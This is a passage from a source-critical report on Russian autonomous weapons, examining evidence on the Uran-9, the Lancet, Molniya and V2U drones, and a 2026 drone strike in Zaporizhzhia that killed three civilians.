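The same works are less cautious about individual products. Allik and colleagues described the Uran-9, which they attributed to Kalashnikov, as having a remotely operated turret, but wrote without citing a source that Kalashnikov's Soratnik "can operate in fully automatic mode". Nadibaidze, who called Rostec the largest state corporation developing AI-based and autonomous systems, cited two Russian press articles for her statement that the Soratnik "has integrated neural networks" and had the potential for an autonomous mode. Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues included the Soratnik in a table of ground vehicles "deployed by the Russian armed forces", although their text calls it a concept and Kalashnikov had said it would not mass-produce the vehicle. They were more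 careful with Rostec's loitering munitions, attributing the news of tests in Syria to Rostec. Edmonds and colleagues wrote that state-owned companies led Russian AI work and depended heavily on federal money, and that some Russians feared this discouraged technical risk-taking. RAND's summary mentions neither Kalashnikov nor Rostec.

The 30% goal is older than the English-language articles of December 2015. Nadibaidze attributes it to the Defence Ministry's 2014 robotics programme and cites an article published by the Russian outlet RBC on 6 November 2014, under a headline about the ministry's promise to raise the share of robots in its armament to 30%. This makes the ministry a likelier origin than the Military-Industrial Commission. The 2030 deadline in some accounts may come from elsewhere. Allik and colleagues quote a Russian expert who wrote in 2016 that the US armed forces expected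 robots to make up 30% of their combat vehicles by 2030.

The specialists' judgments are not fully independent either. Bendett contributed to both the CNA and the Chatham House studies, and the Chatham House tables of weapons draw on CNA's. Nadibaidze cites both, along with Allik and colleagues. But unlike most of the July 2017 articles, these works also draw on many Russian sources of their own, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the newspapers'.

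Public statements are good evidence of what the Defence Ministry said it wanted and how a company described its product. Sometimes they are also enough to refute a claim. Bellingcat could check the Latakia story because it included a specific hill, a tower and a death toll. Kalashnikov's announcement included no test, place or customer, so there was nothing comparable to check. Nadibaidze wrote that capabilities are difficult to assess from media reports and manufacturers' information. Finding out whether the gun waited for an operator's approval would have required access to the gun or its software.

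## What trials, combat and recovered weapons show

Outsiders have more than the makers' statements with which to judge the weapons that Russia used in Syria and Ukraine. Russian specialists reported faults, and Ukrainian investigators took wreckage apart. This evidence is only indirectly relevant to Kalashnikov's 2017 module, which is not among those weapons.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

The closest comparison is the Uran-9, a 12-ton ground robot from the same years with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. An operator controls it by radio. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, says it also has "some limited ability" to find and engage enemies without manual direction, but the main faults that Russian specialists reported from Syria involved the remote control.

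Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Defence Ministry institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. Among low buildings, operators could control the robot from only 300 to 500 metres away on average, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank*. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Task & Purpose gives the intended control range as about 2,800 metres, though that figure may assume open ground. We can't calculate a failure rate from the 19 losses of control without the total operating time, but the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, judged that they made the robot "practically useless on the battlefield".

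The Uran-9's sensors and weapons also lacked stabilisation and were useless while it moved, according to Overt Defense's *Russia's Killer UGV "Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks"* (2019). Even when it stood still, delays in carrying out fire commands made it hard to hit targets that appeared only briefly. An unidentified analyst quoted in the article thought ground robots would not be ready for such tasks for another 10 to 15 years.

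The army adopted the Uran-9 anyway. In January 2019 Vladimir Dmitriev, who had described the 2017 module's software and by then ran Kalashnikov, said the robot had entered service and its first production batch was nearly finished, according to Military Periscope (2019), which names Kalashnikov as the manufacturer. Entry into Russian service is therefore weak evidence that a robot works.

None of this shows whether Kalashnikov's module could recognise targets, as the company claimed. Bolting the turret to a guard post and wiring it to its operator would have avoided the radio problem and the need to shoot on the move, both of which it would have faced on a vehicle. The lost connections in Syria support Allik and colleagues' practical argument for autonomy, but an autonomous robot would still need to be able to aim.

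### Kronshtadt, Lancet and the ordinary Molniya

In Ukraine, most of the evidence comes from drones. Kateryna Bondar examined several of them in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. She used official documents and statements, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some of them closed or semi-closed, and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel, but no classified material. Foreign specialists on the Russian military helped her check technical interpretations. These sources are better for tracing how a drone developed and how soldiers encountered it than for establishing what its software decided in flight, because engineers have reasons to promote their work and soldiers under attack see only the result.

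Kronshtadt, a private drone maker, had the most ambitious plans but has shown the fewest results. In 2021 it presented the Grom, a large combat drone that would direct up to ten small ones and reassign their tasks in flight. The Grom was still in development in 2024. Bondar found no verifiable evidence that Kronshtadt's swarms had reached the battlefield, and the Ukrainian personnel she consulted could not confirm any use of them. She argues that Russia would probably have used a swarm if Kronshtadt had built one, because it has been willing to try unfinished weapons in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took apart the company's Orion drones also found none of the advanced computing hardware that onboard AI usually needs. Rostec's 2026 swarm test took place on a proving ground, so it isn't evidence of combat use.

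The Lancet, a loitering munition made by ZALA, has a much longer combat record. The Institute for Science and International Security identifies ZALA as a Kalashnikov subsidiary. Analysts and journalists had linked the Lancet to more than 4,000 uses in Ukraine by November 2025, according to DefenseMirror's *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* (2025). Usually, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew choose a target and pass its position and picture to the Lancet. One operator said in an interview that for the final approach he could switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". Bondar connects the name with IRRA, the image-recognition software on ZALA's civilian drones. This is plausible but rests mainly on the similar name. Even if she is right, the operator described terminal guidance towards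 a target that a person had chosen.

How much the software does in that last stage is also disputed. ZALA (2025) said that Lancets had hit several uncrewed boats and a self-propelled gun retreating at about 90 kilometres per hour, but hits on fast targets can come from either good tracking software or a good pilot. ZALA was also credited with a strike on a Ukrainian Magura V7 sea drone that at first looked like evidence of autonomous guidance, though Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the video looked more like a human pilot's. They had footage but not the munition's software or flight data, so their opinion casts doubt on autonomous guidance but doesn't rule it out.

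Molniya ("Lightning") is a much cruder drone. (Kronshtadt had used the same name for the small drones in its planned swarm.) Volunteers and civilian engineers first built it in garage workshops from foam and plywood, and reports of its use in battle began in May 2024. The state then paid to expand production and had a company called Sudoplatov oversee it. The basic model reportedly cost about $300 at first, while a Lancet is commonly estimated to cost $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined Molniya-2 and about 400 Lancets. Bondar took those counts from the Russian news site www1.ru, so they are not an independent tally, but even if they are off by a fair amount, Molniya-2 launches would probably still outnumber Lancet launches.

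By the time of Bondar's study, every mass-produced Molniya had limited AI. The operator locks onto a target, and the software then follows a moving, high-contrast patch in the camera image, even if jamming cuts the radio link. It cannot distinguish a tank from a bus. StateWatch's *"Molniya" with AI* (2025) called it "a video tracker marketed as artificial intelligence". On this evidence, the ordinary Molniya was a remote-controlled weapon with terminal guidance. Bondar argues that expensive, sophisticated drones struggle to compete with simple, cheap ones that are reliable enough.

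### The case for the V2U

The V2U is Bondar's main example of a Russian weapon that selects its own targets. It is a propeller-driven loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms. Its first known use in combat was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). That June, Ukraine's military intelligence service said the drone's key feature was its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", as quoted in Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025).

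Investigators found that recovered V2Us carried a small Nvidia computer powerful enough to run image recognition in flight. Bondar counted 705 AI-relevant components in a Ukrainian database of parts from Russian drones, including an Nvidia module from a ZALA reconnaissance drone, but warns that such parts don't by themselves confirm autonomy.

The software is stronger evidence. The V2U reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a widely available neural network that finds objects in images. Bondar writes that the V2U recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". That sounds more like the Molniya's tracker, because a YOLO network normally assigns a category to each object it finds. If the report about YOLOv5 is right, the V2U can probably tell a truck from a building, though its accuracy would depend on its training.

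V2U drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, through which an operator could fly them by video. Examples from October and November had no modem or other external communications, so nobody could have approved an attack by one of them after launch.

The lack of a modem and the presence of recognition software together make a good case that the later V2Us could select targets, although Bondar does not specify which of the recovered drones contained the software. Neither finding is enough alone, because a drone without a modem may still be flying to coordinates that a person chose, as cruise missiles have done for decades, and recognition software may only help a drone home in on an object chosen before launch. Bondar's executive summary is suitably cautious in saying that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, but her chapter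 on the V2U omits the word "likely".

The combat incident Bondar cites is less convincing. In May 2025 seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist who works closely with the military, said they apparently detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, formed a circle and dived. He thought colours painted on their wings helped them identify one another. Bondar says the drones left a planned mission to attack these targets, and she treats the incident as autonomous target selection by a group.

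But the attack came before the June and July interceptions, when V2Us still carried modems. Human pilots could have spotted the vehicles on video, gathered the drones and attacked, and coloured wings would have helped them too. Beskrestnov may have had other grounds for his conclusion, but the modem-free drones of the autumn are not evidence for it, because they came later. Bondar herself says that the idea that drones coordinate by wing markings "cannot be confirmed with certainty".

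Long War Journal suggested that, if the drones did choose those targets, either the software could not reliably separate civilian from military targets or its developers had told it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often use them. Calibre Defence, a British defence publication, thought that recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers was "very achievable" because they look so different from anything else nearby. It added that both armies use civilian vehicles for much of their transport. Even if a network can recognise a van, it often can't tell from an image who is inside.

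### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

In 2026 investigators reported similar evidence from a Molniya, the drone that had previously needed an operator to choose its target. Ukrainian forces first shot down "AI-equipped" Molniyas in late June, near Zaporizhzhia, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026). Simple AI guidance was already standard, so "AI-equipped" presumably meant a new version. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported mass use of AI-equipped Molniyas in the area at the start of July, according to Novinky's *Rusové v Záporoží hromadně nasadili autonomní drony s AI* (2026).

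On 6 July one of these drones killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August. According to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), its account of how the drone worked comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others.

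The experts said that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Inside the drones, the experts found Nvidia computers of the same family as the V2U's. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so they could read the stored terrain images it used to stay on course and the code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack. They concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software would choose a final target such as a propane tank.

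Outsiders could confirm only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia computer in each. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Nvidia denied selling them in Russia but said that resellers offer them widely. The claim about targeting, however, depends on code that Ukrainian experts read and described. Ukraine is a party to the war and has an interest in showing that Russian weapons are reckless, but its experts' account is specific enough for outside specialists to check if Ukraine released the code.

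That code matters more than the missing antennas because it is the evidence that the drone was not just a cheap cruise missile with a fixed aiming point. If the account is accurate, the drone was an autonomous weapon within narrow limits, since a person had chosen the petrol station and the software was to choose an object there. A V2U that searched a district for vehicles would be choosing from a much wider range of targets.

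The deaths also don't show that the targeting software worked. The three people died because the drone failed to get around a building, hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target. Nobody was at the controls to correct its course, and it may never have selected a tank.

Several outlets called the strike a first. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) described it as apparently the first case in which AI-operated equipment had killed anyone. Bondar made the narrower claim that it was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. Dubow (2026) was more careful in the text of *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* than in its headline, writing that the strike "may be the first case" of Russia using such a drone.

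The broadest version of the claim is probably wrong. A Ukrainian drone maker has reported earlier autonomous killings of Russian soldiers, though it too is an interested party. Ukraine has been testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, but Meduza wrote that nobody had reported deaths from those attacks. The narrower version also depends on how one reads the V2U's record. In April Bondar had written that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties", which may include deaths or mean only injuries.

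### Who built the autonomous drones

No public account identifies who wrote the targeting software for either drone. Long War Journal wrote in June 2025 that the V2U's developer was unclear, and Bondar's chapter on the drone names no maker. Ukrainian intelligence identified two Russian and two Chinese firms that helped produce and assemble the V2U, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. Whether a Rostec company had any role is unknown.

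Sudoplatov's role in producing the ordinary Molniya doesn't establish that it created the autonomous version. A study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, and the news site AIN reported in November 2026 that Molniyas use a navigation module called Susanin, which also guides two types of Russian long-range drone. Molfar and AIN describe it as a small computer that navigates by comparing camera images with stored ones. They say more powerful computers, such as Nvidia's, are suitable for choosing targets, which is a different task. They also argue that an error rate of 25% would hardly matter to an attacker with enough cheap drones. Such errors would still endanger people near the wrong target.

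The arms makers in this report do have a part in drone AI, mostly through ZALA. Ukraine included ZALA in a sanctions package against makers of AI-equipped drones and their suppliers, according to the National Security and Defense Council's *President enacts NSDC decision on sanctions against companies*. But ZALA's best-documented weapon, the Lancet, attacks targets that people choose. Bondar reports that in August 2025 Kalashnikov formed a partnership with Project Archangel, a volunteer drone-training network, to evaluate independent developers' drones and select some for larger-scale production. There is no public evidence that the V2U or the autonomous Molniya came through that partnership.
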